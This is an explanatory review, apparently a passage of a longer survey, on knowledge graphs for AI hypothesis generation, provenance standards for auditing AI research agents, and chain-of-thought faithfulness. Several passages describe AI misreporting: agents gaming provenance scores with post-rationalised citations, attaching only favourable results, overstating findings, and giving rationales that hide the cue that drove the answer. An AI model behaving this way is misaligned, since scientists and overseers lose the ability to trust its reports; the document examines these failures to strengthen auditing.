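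The paths also suggest that the recorded answer may be wrong. AST is a liver enzyme that doctors measure to detect liver damage. Carbon tetrachloride raises it, and silymarin can lower it. "AST" is also an alternative name for the gene SLC17A5. The software that built the graph seems to have filed articles about the enzyme under the gene. If so, KG-CoI's answer was marked correct because it matched an extraction error. A biologist who opened the articles behind the links would probably notice this quickly, which is a good argument for including the links. A program that only compares the model's steps with the graph would miss it.

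### Predicting relations that appeared later

A year later, the same group tried to keep the answers out of the models' training data. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced TruthHypo, a test that divides PubTator3 by publication date. Models could use relations and abstracts from before 2023, and had to predict relations from articles published from 2024 onwards. The researchers excluded any pair that the earlier literature linked and kept only relations that more than one article reported. About a third of the resulting 2,024 questions had the answer "no relation". All four models were trained only on text from before 2024.

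| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge alone | 43.2% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| With graph facts | 43.7% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 62.2% |
| With literature | 44.8% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| With both | 39.6% | 58.0% | 59.9% | 67.0% |

Graph facts raised the larger Llama model's accuracy by 8 points but, on their own, made almost no difference to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 5 points with both graph facts and literature, although literature alone slightly lowered it. The smallest model did worse with both sources than with neither. Its accuracy with both was 39.6%, below the 41.0% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. All four models are now obsolete, and current ones may handle the combination better.

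The date split makes TruthHypo a more convincing test of prediction than the deleted links in KG-CoI. PubTator3 also supplied the correct answers, however, so the split doesn't remove errors in the graph. Requiring more than one article protects against an isolated mistake, but if PubTator3 confuses an enzyme with a gene, it will probably do so in many articles.

Xiong and colleagues also examined whether hypotheses with well-supported rationales are more likely to be correct. Their checker, KnowHD, splits a rationale into small claims, searches the graph and the earlier abstracts for each one, and uses a language model to judge whether what it finds entails the claim. The groundedness score is the share of claims that pass. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61.0% of the time with both sources available, and 72.8% of the time when its groundedness score was above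 80%. The score is therefore useful for choosing which hypotheses to test first, although more than a quarter of the answers scoring above 80% were wrong.

The score also depends on which source KnowHD checks the claims against. It found support in the literature for only 51.1% of GPT-4o-mini's claims about chemicals and genes when the model had been given graph facts, compared with 67.3% when it had been given no extra information. This is odd, because the graph was extracted from the literature. Either the search missed the relevant abstracts, or many of the claims went beyond them.

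In a smaller study, two experts compared 54 pairs of freely written hypotheses and preferred the better-grounded one 59.3% of the time. If that means 32 of the 54 pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The reported p-value of 0.027 makes the result look stronger because it treats the shares of preferences for each side as independent samples, although they must add up to 100%.

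### BioDisco

*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher scores on TruthHypo. BioDisco is a group of agents that query a biomedical graph called PrimeKG, search PubMed, and propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. On a sample of 300 questions, its hypotheses implied the correct relation 90% of the time for chemicals and genes, 82% for diseases and genes, and 83% for pairs of genes.

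These results aren't comparable with the ones above. Ke and colleagues left out the "no relation" questions, so a guess would be right about half the time. More seriously, they allowed BioDisco to search articles published up to December 2024, but the relations it had to predict come from articles published from 2024 onwards, so it could have found some of the answers in its search.

The other test had a proper cut-off date. BioDisco received the background to 134 hypotheses published in August 2023, could search only articles from before that year, and used a version of GPT-3.5 whose knowledge ended in September 2021. The median cosine similarity between its hypotheses and the published ones was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between unrelated published hypotheses. This shows that BioDisco stayed on the subject, but it is weak evidence that the predictions were right, because a hypothesis with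 the opposite conclusion could also score highly.

Access to the graph and the literature made the hypotheses seem more novel and significant to a language-model judge, but not clearly more verifiable. Nine human experts likewise found the revised hypotheses more novel than the first drafts but not consistently more verifiable. Ke and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between novelty and verifiability, since ideas that are easy to test are more likely to have been tested already.

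### A path with a missing layer

*From Papers to Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a graph for a much narrower subject, flexible sensors made from conductive fibres. The system is called MS3 after the four layers of each path: Material, Sensor, Signal and System. The graph covers 13,689 papers and contains 26,648 complete or partial paths.

Suppose a paper describes a nylon yarn with a silver coating, knitted into a strip whose electrical resistance rises as it stretches, but does not mention any use for it. MS3 would store something like this:

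| Layer | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Nylon yarn with a silver coating | Passage in the methods |
| Sensor | Knitted strip that responds to strain | Passage in the methods |
| Signal | Resistance rises as the strip stretches | Passage in the results |
| System | Absent | None |

A directly prompted model might well add "for monitoring a patient's breathing", because many papers on such yarns mention health monitoring. MS3 leaves the layer empty, and the model that writes the answer may reply that the evidence is insufficient. If the paper had proposed a breathing monitor without building one, MS3 would have recorded it as a proposal, separately from any demonstrated system. An empty layer can still mislead, since the extraction program may have missed something in the paper.

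Three adapted versions of the language model Qwen2.5-72B build the paths. One copies evidence from the paper, one identifies the terms for each layer, and one assembles them. A program then removes any excerpt that doesn't match the paper's text, ignoring differences such as spacing, and discards a path if none of its evidence remains. Verification raised the share of full paths that were correct from 43% to 74%. Matching the text confirms that the words are in the paper, but a path can still connect them wrongly, as about a quarter of the full paths evidently did.

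### How much did MS3 help?

Chen and colleagues had ten language models answer questions about the sensors with different kinds of help. These are the average scores:

| What the model received | Correctness | Citation support | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 28.1% | – | 19.8% |
| Web search results | 55.6% | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Full text of the right paper | 76.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
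| MS3 paths and excerpts | 82.5% | 86.1% | 79.8% |

The large lead over web search comes partly from better access to the papers. The search was limited to three queries and four sources, found through bibliographic databases, and some questions gave the title of the paper that MS3 already held. The comparison with the full text is more informative, because there the model already had the right paper. The paths still added 5.8 points, which suggests that organising the evidence can help a model use it.

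However, the benchmark was well suited to MS3. A third of its 300 questions required reconstructing a path, and another 80 were about whether a system had been demonstrated or only proposed, a distinction MS3 records explicitly.

The scores also appear to come from about 30 questions, not 300. A judge marked each answer from 0 to 4, so 30 answers would carry a maximum of 120 marks. All 110 scores for individual models are multiples of 1/120, allowing for rounding. For example, 34.2% is 41/120 and 94.2% is 113/120. With 300 questions, scores could move in steps of 1/1,200, and most should fall between multiples of 1/120. If there were only 30 questions, the 5.8-point lead over the full text would be seven marks per model, which is less than full marks on two questions. MS3 matched or beat the full text for all ten models, but this is weaker evidence than ten independent results because the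 models all answered the same questions. The lead over web search would equal full marks on about eight questions and is harder to dismiss as chance.

A broader test used 200 questions that contained no paper titles, and half of them were outside the graph's subject. MS3 averaged 55.6% on this test and web search 53.6%. The small difference is unsurprising because a graph of fibre sensors has little to offer on other topics. The main limitation of a specialised graph is that it can only help with what someone has chosen to encode. Using both sources raised the average to 60.1%, and nine of the ten models did better with both than with either alone.

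MS3 also finds its paths by keyword and does not follow links from one paper to another. Its results are evidence about answering questions from papers, but they give little evidence about whether a graph helps a model make a connection like Swanson's.

### Storing whole arguments

*Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a much larger graph, the Large Knowledge Model (LKM), which contains about 1.4 billion claims from across the sciences. Its basic unit is a full statement instead of a triple, and it links each conclusion to its premises, the reasoning steps between them and the conditions under which it holds. For the 1989 trial, a graph like this could record that the patients had primary Raynaud's and took fish oil for six weeks. The LKM also stores weak points in an argument, such as a result from a single run.

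The team tested the effect on citations with the question sets that Asai and colleagues built for OpenScholar. GPT-4o wrote each answer from the top ten papers, and in one version it also received the reasoning graphs of the top three. Adding the graphs raised the citation F1 score from 53.4 to 58.7 on the computer-science questions and from 56.3 to 61.4 on questions from several fields.

This is a fairly good comparison because both versions used the same papers. But the graphs also gave the writer more text about the three most relevant papers. A third version, with an equal amount of ordinary text from those papers, would help separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra text. Without the reasoning graphs, searching LKM was no better than using a commercial search service, which scored 53.5 on the computer-science questions with the same reranking.

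Huang and colleagues also used 279 scientific claims to test how well LKM finds evidence for and against a statement. With 50 papers retrieved per claim, LKM found 818 of 1,125 known pairs of a claim and a relevant paper, while the benchmark's own retriever found 443. LKM also found 67.8% of the contradicting evidence, compared with 47.4% for the benchmark's retriever. Human annotators had labelled only 460 of the pairs. The rest came from the two systems' own results and were counted if two automatic judges agreed on them.

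A language model checked 3,904 stored items against the 100 papers they were extracted from, and experts reviewed every item it flagged. They confirmed errors in 0.97% of the items checked. This rate is low, but it excludes any errors the model didn't flag and anything important the extraction omitted. If the same rate applies to the whole graph, about 14 million of its claims are wrong. Typical errors included a reversed direction or a correct number attached to the wrong thing, which a reader is unlikely to notice without opening the paper.

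LKM treats two claims as the same only if their wording is identical. "Fish oil delays attacks" and "omega-3 supplements delay attacks" remain separate entries, which the system links because their embeddings are similar. Keeping them separate avoids merging claims that differ in an important detail. But a cluster of similar claims can include contradictory ones, so a reader can't treat its size as a count of the evidence in favour.

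### Links and summaries that no paper contains

Some graphs include links that a model has predicted. *FIG-MAC* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divided 26,917 papers on artificial intelligence into research questions and solutions, then added "inspired" links from a solution in one paper to a question in another, even where neither paper cites the other. A language model trained on expert-labelled examples assigned many of these links, and a neural network predicted more. The resulting paths are supposed to be traceable, and a reader can see every paper on them. However, there may be no passage anywhere that confirms an "inspired" link, so it is better to treat each one as a small hypothesis.

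The team's scoring method makes this worse. Its "provenance-adjusted novelty" rises as a hypothesis becomes less similar to its sources and as the sources become less similar to one another. FIG-MAC did well partly because its hypotheses had an average similarity of only 0.276 to their sources, compared with 0.473 and 0.580 for two other systems. Distance from the sources may indicate originality, but the score does not test whether the sources support the hypothesis, and a hypothesis unrelated to its sources would score even better on this part of the measure.

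A graph can also make an answer harder to trace if the system answers from summaries of the graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG groups closely connected entities into communities and has a language model write a report on each. Its global search mode answers questions from these reports. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research*, point out that such an answer can be traced only to a cluster of papers, because each report blends many sources. Ordinary passage retrieval can usually trace an answer to a single paragraph, so it would be better for a physician who wants to check a claim about one trial.

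GraphRAG can be expensive too. From just 50 papers on Alzheimer's disease, it produced 67 reports at the most general level and another 742 at the next two levels. Xu and colleagues estimated that reading those 742 reports would add about $0.90 to the cost of every question, assuming 500 tokens (word pieces) per report and GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million tokens. Cheaper models lower this cost, but it still grows with the number of reports. Adding new papers also means indexing the whole collection again.

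Other designs avoid much of this overhead. LKM and LightRAG, the other system that Xu and colleagues tested, can both add papers without rebuilding their graphs. LKM answered searches in a median of 0.74 seconds with 50 clients using it at once. A language model must still process every paper during the initial extraction, which may take more work than it saves for a few questions about a small collection.

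### Which facts in the graph matter?

Readers may assume that a path shown beside a hypothesis led to it. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the graph affects hypotheses about battery materials. They gave three models 100 problems, each with a graph of 15 to 18 triples on topics such as why a battery fails and what might prevent it. They then removed triples, shuffled them, or replaced them with irrelevant or false ones.

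The models differed greatly in how much of the graph they used. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned 29 percentage points more of the entities in a relevant graph than in an irrelevant one. The difference was 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.8 points for Mistral 7B, which seems to have made little use of the graph's content.

About half of the triples were often enough to produce a hypothesis close to the one from the full graph. Sourav and colleagues' method of choosing the most relevant triples worked, but random selections also recovered much of the effect, so the graphs evidently contained much redundancy. Some graphs also included the outcome that the original researchers had claimed, which revealed part of the answer. When Sourav and colleagues removed those triples, the hypotheses matched the graph's relations less closely, but eight of the remaining triples still worked about as well as all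 of them.

A materials scientist rated hypotheses for five of the problems without knowing which graph the model had received. On a scale from 1 to 5, average faithfulness to the evidence rose from 2.0 without a graph to 3.8 with eight triples and 4.2 with the full graph. Scientific plausibility barely changed, at 3.8, 3.8 and 4.0. Ratings from one person on five problems are weak evidence, but they fit the rest of the study, in which the graph made hypotheses more specific without necessarily making them more likely to be true.

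False triples could also influence the models, and those about something central to the problem changed the hypothesis more than those about a side issue. An extraction error in the middle of a path could therefore carry over into the hypothesis, with a source that appears to support it.

Even without a graph, the models' hypotheses contained many of the facts that the full graph would have supplied, presumably because the models had learned them in training. A match between a path and a hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the model used the path. Sourav and colleagues could detect the graph's influence only by changing the graph and rerunning the model. Because the triples overlap, removing them one at a time may understate that influence, as it can with overlapping training documents.

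## What must an agent record so that its claims can be audited?

The researchers who altered the battery-materials graphs knew exactly which facts each model had received. A scientist who gets a finished report from an agent can know this only if the software around the model recorded which facts the model received. Even then, the record may run to thousands of lines and not show which ones matter for a particular claim.

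### Logs and provenance

Suppose an agent spends an hour on Raynaud's syndrome and proposes fish oil. Part of its log might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Search for "Raynaud's blood viscosity", 34 results |
| 10:05 | Open article 12 |
| 10:31 | Search for "lower blood viscosity", 50 results |
| 10:40 | Open article 61 |
| 10:58 | Write report |

A log records what ran and when. With provenance, the physician would also see that the claim about viscous blood rests on a passage in article 12, that the claim about fish oil rests on article 61, and that the hypothesis joins the two. The physician would also see whether the agent found a trial that showed no benefit and what it did about it. The log above is consistent with this account, but it is also consistent with the agent having opened both articles and used neither.

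The order of entries can also mislead. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that a late step may use a file from many steps earlier, while two neighbouring steps may be unrelated.

### The W3C model

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general vocabulary for provenance that predates language-model agents. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, an article or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The word "agent" is therefore broader here than elsewhere in this subject.

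| Relation in PROV | Fish-oil example |
|---|---|
| Used | Writing the report → article 12 |
| WasGeneratedBy | The hypothesis → writing the report |
| WasDerivedFrom | The hypothesis → article 12 |
| WasAssociatedWith | Writing the report → the language model |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | The language model → the physician |

A program can record the first two relations automatically, because the article went into the prompt and the hypothesis came out. Derivation is harder to record because it requires some influence. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but we wouldn't normally say that the painting derives from it. Similarly, if an agent had 40 abstracts in its prompt, the reader wants to know which of them influenced the hypothesis. PROV provides a way to record the answer, but W3C deliberately left open how anyone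 establishes it.

The core relations also omit support and contradiction. If an agent proposes fish oil because it misread a trial that found no benefit, the hypothesis does derive from the trial, although the trial counts against it. W3C designed PROV for extension, so developers can add the missing relations. PROV can already record the plan that an activity was meant to follow, which an auditor could compare with what ran, and the provenance of the provenance record itself, including who wrote it.

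### Four measures

Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, which adds links between claims and evidence. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the agent's output, a provenance graph and the cited sources. A system does not meet this definition if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs.

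The graph has three kinds of node. A source node contains an identifier, a link, an excerpt and a time. A reasoning node contains an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that produced it. A claim node contains a statement and its position in the report. An edge between nodes has the type "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". Each "supports" edge also has a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the entailment.

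Rasheed and colleagues define four measures on this graph:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{c \in C : \pi(c) \text{ is complete}\}|}{|C|} \qquad \text{soundness} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(c,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[v(c,s) > \tau\right]$$

$$\text{transparency} = \frac{|D|}{|K|} \qquad \text{effort} = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{sample}}|} \sum_{c \in C_{\text{sample}}} T_c$$

Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to their sources. Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source entails the claim with a strength above a set threshold. It is close to citation precision. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a sampled claim.

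### Four sources and three claims

In the paper's example, a system investigates whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate than parametric knowledge alone. It finds four sources and makes three claims: that retrieval raises accuracy by 14–18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the gains hold across model sizes and subjects. In the first version, the system goes straight from sources to claims, and only the first claim has a complete path. One source conflicts with the first claim and another with the third, but the answer omits both conflicts.

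| Measure | Calculation for the first version | Score | Reported score with reasoning nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 of 3 claims has a complete path | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Soundness | 1 of 4 citations passes the entailment test | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Transparency | 0 of 2 conflicts reported | 0 | 1.0 |

The paper gives two explanations for the score of 0.25. According to the text, one of four claim nodes has a complete path, but there are only three claims, and complete paths count towards coverage, not this score. According to the caption, one of four claim-source pairs is valid. This matches the formula, so the score is right and the explanation in the text is wrong.

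The two conflicts don't quite fit the definition either, because the formula counts sources that contradict each other, while the example counts sources that contradict claims. This doesn't affect a score of 0, but it matters for the second version, where the description names only one conflict that the system reported, about model size. If both conflicts count and the system reported one, transparency would be 0.5.

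It also isn't obvious how soundness could rise to 1.0 with the same four sources, since adding a reasoning node can't make a source entail a claim it contradicts. The second version must have changed its claims or its citations, for instance by limiting the third claim to the model sizes someone had tested. That would be an improvement, but it would come from checking and rewriting the claims, and a system could add the extra nodes without doing either.

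### How a weak trail could score well

Rasheed and colleagues write that soundness uses formal verification to prove entailment, but their example relies on scores from natural language inference, in which a trained model estimates whether one text follows from another. These estimates are often wrong. Soundness also depends on the threshold, which Rasheed and colleagues leave each field to choose. If four citations had strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2, soundness would be 0.75 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.25 with a threshold of 0.7.

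Hypotheses raise a more serious problem, because soundness compares a claim with one source at a time. "Fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's" doesn't follow from either of the two literatures Swanson joined alone, so his argument would score 0. A system could improve its score by proposing only what a single paper already says. It would make more sense to score the support for each premise, then judge separately whether the premises together make the hypothesis worth testing.

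Transparency covers only conflicts among the sources the system retrieved. If the system searched only for favourable trials, it would probably have no conflicts to report, and transparency would be undefined (0 divided by 0).

Audit effort is the most direct of the four because it involves people checking claims. However, a reviewer can also finish quickly by trusting a neat diagram, so reports of audit time need to include the number of errors found. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an automatic substitute, but this count would rate one vague citation as easier to audit than five precise ones.

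A system could also get perfect coverage and soundness with post-rationalised citations, which a model attaches to an answer it already has, if it then wrote reasoning nodes to connect the two. Both measures depend only on the finished graph, and the definitions give a time to source nodes but not to reasoning or claim nodes, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the answer came first. Rasheed and colleagues want validation to run while the agent writes, but none of their measures would show that a developer had skipped this. For a reviewer to check the order, software outside the model's control would have to date every entry and block later changes.

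### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives an agent seven tools with which it can propose a hypothesis, attach evidence, refine or merge hypotheses, declare a verdict, and look up what it has recorded. Each change adds a new event to a registry that never overwrites or deletes old ones. Every event contains a hash of the previous event, which is a short code calculated from that event's contents. If someone altered an early event, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next event. Someone who controlled the whole file could recalculate all the hashes, so it would be wise to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere.

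When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it states its belief (the probability that the hypothesis is true) and gives a reason. It then runs a test, attaches the result and states a new belief. The registry lets the agent change its belief only if the attached evidence passes a check. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its belief is at least 0.8, and refuted only if its belief is at most 0.2. It can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, giving a reason.

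In one example, a hypothesis started at 0.35, and a piece of evidence lowered it to 0.16. An auditor can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong the agent took this evidence to be:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds fell from 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, to 0.16/0.84, or 0.19, so the last fraction must be about 0.35. The agent in effect treated the result as nearly three times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A materials scientist could look at the simulation and decide whether it deserved that much weight. The protocol doesn't include this calculation, since the agent states only its probabilities before and after the result.

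Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about crystals. For each family of compounds, the agent had to find out which structure is most stable according to a fixed machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, and explain why. In one family, a textbook explanation based on electron arrangements began at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. A refined version began at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent then turned to an exception, which it kept in its final rule. A reader can follow these failures in the registry, whereas a final report might have mentioned only the rule.

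Another experiment compared the agent with a planning-style agent, which makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. Both had the same goal, computational tools and base model (GPT-5.5), and each did three runs. Of the planning agent's classified steps, 83% were tests and none were belief updates. For the agent using the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78% of the time.

Much of this difference follows from the design. The agent with the protocol had a tool whose use counted as a belief update, and its prompt included instructions for handling hypotheses. The planning agent had neither. A language model also classified the planning agent's free text, so a change of belief written there could still have been counted, but the agent had no particular reason to write one. The comparison therefore shows that the protocol gets an agent to state its beliefs, but not that it improves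 the agent's conclusions.

The main weakness is that the agent both vouches for its own evidence and sets its own beliefs. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was later overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high starting values only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, so the threshold alone would not force the agent to test them further. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor agent next, and the registry would make either fairly easy to add.

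The registry also contains only what the agent records in it. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them. This failure was easy to spot because the hypotheses stayed open. If an agent attached only favourable results, the registry would look complete, and an auditor would need the ordinary log of computations to find the missing ones.

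### Checking the evidence before writing

*EviGraph* (Ren, Li et al., 2026) uses a graph to decide what an agent does next. The graph connects a problem, a gap in earlier research, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. A language model inspects the graph for links that don't hold. If it finds a weak node, the system regenerates that node and everything that depends on it, and returns to an earlier version if the repair makes things worse. The system starts writing the paper only when every claim kept in the graph has a valid chain of evidence.

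In one run, the research gap concerned needlessly complicated text classifiers, but the hypothesis was about patterns of attention inside a language model. The experiment ran without errors, so a log would have shown no problem. The inspector detected the mismatch, and the system replaced the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim in that order. An auditor should be able to see the discarded versions too, because the final graph makes it look as if the agent had the right hypothesis from the start.

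Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research systems, using the same language model for all three.

| System | Claims with support in the run's records | Reported values that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |

EviGraph's claims were the best supported, but more than 60% still lacked support. This is surprising because the system withholds the paper until its evidence is in order. Ren and colleagues explain that a language model extracted the claims from the finished papers and included broad or implicit ones. The writing model may also have added claims that were never in the graph. Language models also judged whether the claims were supported, so we can't tell how much each explanation accounts for the unsupported claims until people check a sample. NanoResearch's results show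 that a paper can report its numbers accurately and still draw conclusions its experiments don't support.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, cites either a paper or a notebook for every statement in its final reports (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). A notebook is a file that contains an analysis with its code and results. The system receives a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse data while others search the literature, and they share results through a structured store called a world model. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

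Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports. The percentages below are as published, and the counts are the only whole numbers that fit those percentages and the total.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of several results | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The synthesis figure is based on 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between these statements and the others.

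The scientists tested the statements but not the citations. Their instructions prohibited opening the linked sources or using them as evidence, so they tried to reproduce each analysis or looked for support in the literature. This is a good test of whether a statement is true, and probably a harder one than reading the cited notebook. But the 82.1% figure doesn't measure how often a cited paper supports its statement, and the study did not test whether the links made checking faster. The rules were also somewhat lenient, since an evaluator could accept a literature statement if parts of it had support and the rest was inconclusive.

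Mitchener and colleagues attribute the poor result for synthesis to Kosmos confusing statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also noted that it tends to overstate its claims. In one report on type 2 diabetes, for example, Kosmos took a genetic variant predicted to disturb the binding of 12 regulatory proteins and checked several databases to see whether those proteins control five nearby genes. One match, for a protein called ATF3, was significant (p = 0.042), but it involved only two of the five genes, and another ATF3 match was not significant (p = 0.31). Even if Kosmos had run only one independent test per protein, without correcting for the number of tests, the chance of at least one significant result would have been about 46% with no real effect. The report nevertheless built ATF3 into a "plausible protective pathway". Other data that the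 team examined later do support a role for one of the two genes, but they don't strengthen the ATF3 result.

Another reason is probably that a synthesis, like the conclusions in deep research reports, goes beyond each of its sources, so a reader who follows the links finds only the premises.

Links to notebooks can also leave out human choices. For a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos produced reports after 8 and 35 cycles. The team found the earlier report more coherent, wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and had a final report generated from these summaries and the analyses of all 35 cycles. The team discloses this in its methods section, but a reader who only clicked from a statement to a notebook would not learn that people had selected and rewritten the storyline.

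Kosmos also shows that Rasheed and colleagues' definition of an auditable agent is ambiguous. A run typically yields three or four accounts with about 25 claims each. If each claim took 15 minutes to check, an audit would last 19 to 25 hours, longer than the run. Academic groups estimated that the same findings would have taken them about six months. Kosmos would therefore fail the test if the effort of generating a claim means the machine's time, but pass easily if it means the time people would have needed. Comparing the audit with human time is more useful to a scientist deciding whether to use the system, while comparing it with machine time matters more to a journal that receives hundreds of such reports.

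### Are logs enough?

Some developers argue that time-stamped logs already provide enough traceability. Logs take few resources to produce, and ordinary code writes them, so the model has less opportunity to omit or embellish what happened. A program can also extract much of the provenance from a log afterwards, as Wu and colleagues do with AgentTrails.

AgentTrails first looks for exact links, such as a file name, identifier or web address that appears in one step and again in a later one. It then collects weaker clues, such as shared search terms, and has a language model propose changes to the graph. The program accepts only changes that refer to existing items and are consistent with the order of events, and it keeps exact links distinguishable from inferred ones. On a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom, the graph showed how several constants went into one intermediate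 value, which then went into two energy calculations and the final frequency.

Inferring links from repeated identifiers works best when tools pass numbers and files to each other. An agent that reads about viscous blood and then searches for fish oil may not repeat any identifier, because the model makes the connection. The accuracy of the inferred links is also unclear. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 links by hand in ten logs and call the early results promising, but give no figures for them.

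Rasheed and colleagues reply that logs contain actions and outputs, but not the reasons for a choice or the way evidence supports a claim. They point to The AI Scientist, whose evaluators had to spend hours reconstructing its mistakes by hand. They are right about the effort, but a reasoning node contains only the reasons the model wrote down, which may not be the actual reasons for its choice. The advantage of the graph is that it records which evidence is supposed to support which claim, so a reader can check the link.

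A small study supports the point about effort. In *Graph of Trace*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a second agent turn a research agent's reports of its work into a graph. Five experts used the graph in seven case studies and rated its usability at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for raw dialogues, logs and code. The 2.51 looks unreliable, because one of the seven scores behind it is 0.8 on a scale that starts at 1, and each score equals the graph's usability rating in the same case study multiplied by 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If these multipliers stand for original ratings of 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, the raw records would average 2.86, and the graph would still be ahead, but by less. The experts also rated how easy it was to follow the agent rather than how many of its errors they caught.

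Five of 125 links in that study's graphs were wrong. The monitoring agent sometimes failed to connect an experiment to the final report, or attached a new line of work to the end of an unrelated one, which made independent experiments appear to follow from each other. A reader who had only the graph could not have noticed these errors.

It therefore seems best to keep both the log and the provenance graph. The scaffold should write the log automatically, and each entry in the graph should point to the log entries it is based on. An auditor can then read the graph to find the important claims, and use the log to check whether the graph is accurate and what it leaves out.

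### A complete record of a bad inference

In one case study, Kosmos analysed brain chemicals from mice whose body temperature had dropped after researchers activated certain neurons. The cooling protects the brain from injury, and Kosmos was asked to find changes in metabolism that might explain this protection. It found lower levels of some building blocks of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, and higher levels of several finished nucleotides, which suggested that the brain was recycling old material. The brain could also have been making more nucleotides from scratch, so Kosmos checked whether their levels rose and fell with those of the raw materials for new production. It found no strong relationship and ruled out that explanation.

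The first finding closely matched the scientists' own analysis of the same data. The second conclusion doesn't follow, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, because the dataset contained the amount of each chemical at only one moment. Those amounts depend on how fast the brain was removing nucleotides as well as how fast it was making them, so finding out how fast it made them would require measuring the chemicals over time.

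A complete record of this analysis would include the data, the code, every correlation and a link from the conclusion to the notebook. Another scientist could rerun the notebook and get exactly the same correlations, but would still have no evidence about the rate of production.

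## Does the written rationale show why the model gave its answer?

A biochemist could find the flaw in Kosmos's argument about nucleotides because the notebook contained the whole argument. It is harder to notice when a model gives a good argument that played no part in how it reached its answer.

### Plausible, valid and faithful

A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader who knows the subject, valid if the conclusion follows from the stated reasons, and faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Kosmos's argument was plausible but not valid. It was probably faithful, in that the system ran the correlations before it drew its conclusion.

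Suppose a chemist gives an agent a solution and asks which of five listed metal ions it contains. The agent runs a flame test and answers "calcium, because the flame was orange-red and no other ion on the list gives that colour". This rationale is plausible and valid. However, the chemist had named the data file "calcium chloride 7", and the agent would have answered "calcium" whatever the colour of the flame. The rationale is therefore unfaithful, although what it says about the flame and the ions is true. The chemist could test for this by renaming the file "potassium chloride 7" and running the agent again. If the answer changes to potassium, the agent was relying on the name and will give a wrong answer when someone mislabels a sample.

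Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation. In the sample examined by *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 16 of 42 medical AI papers presented it as a way to make a model interpretable.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought.

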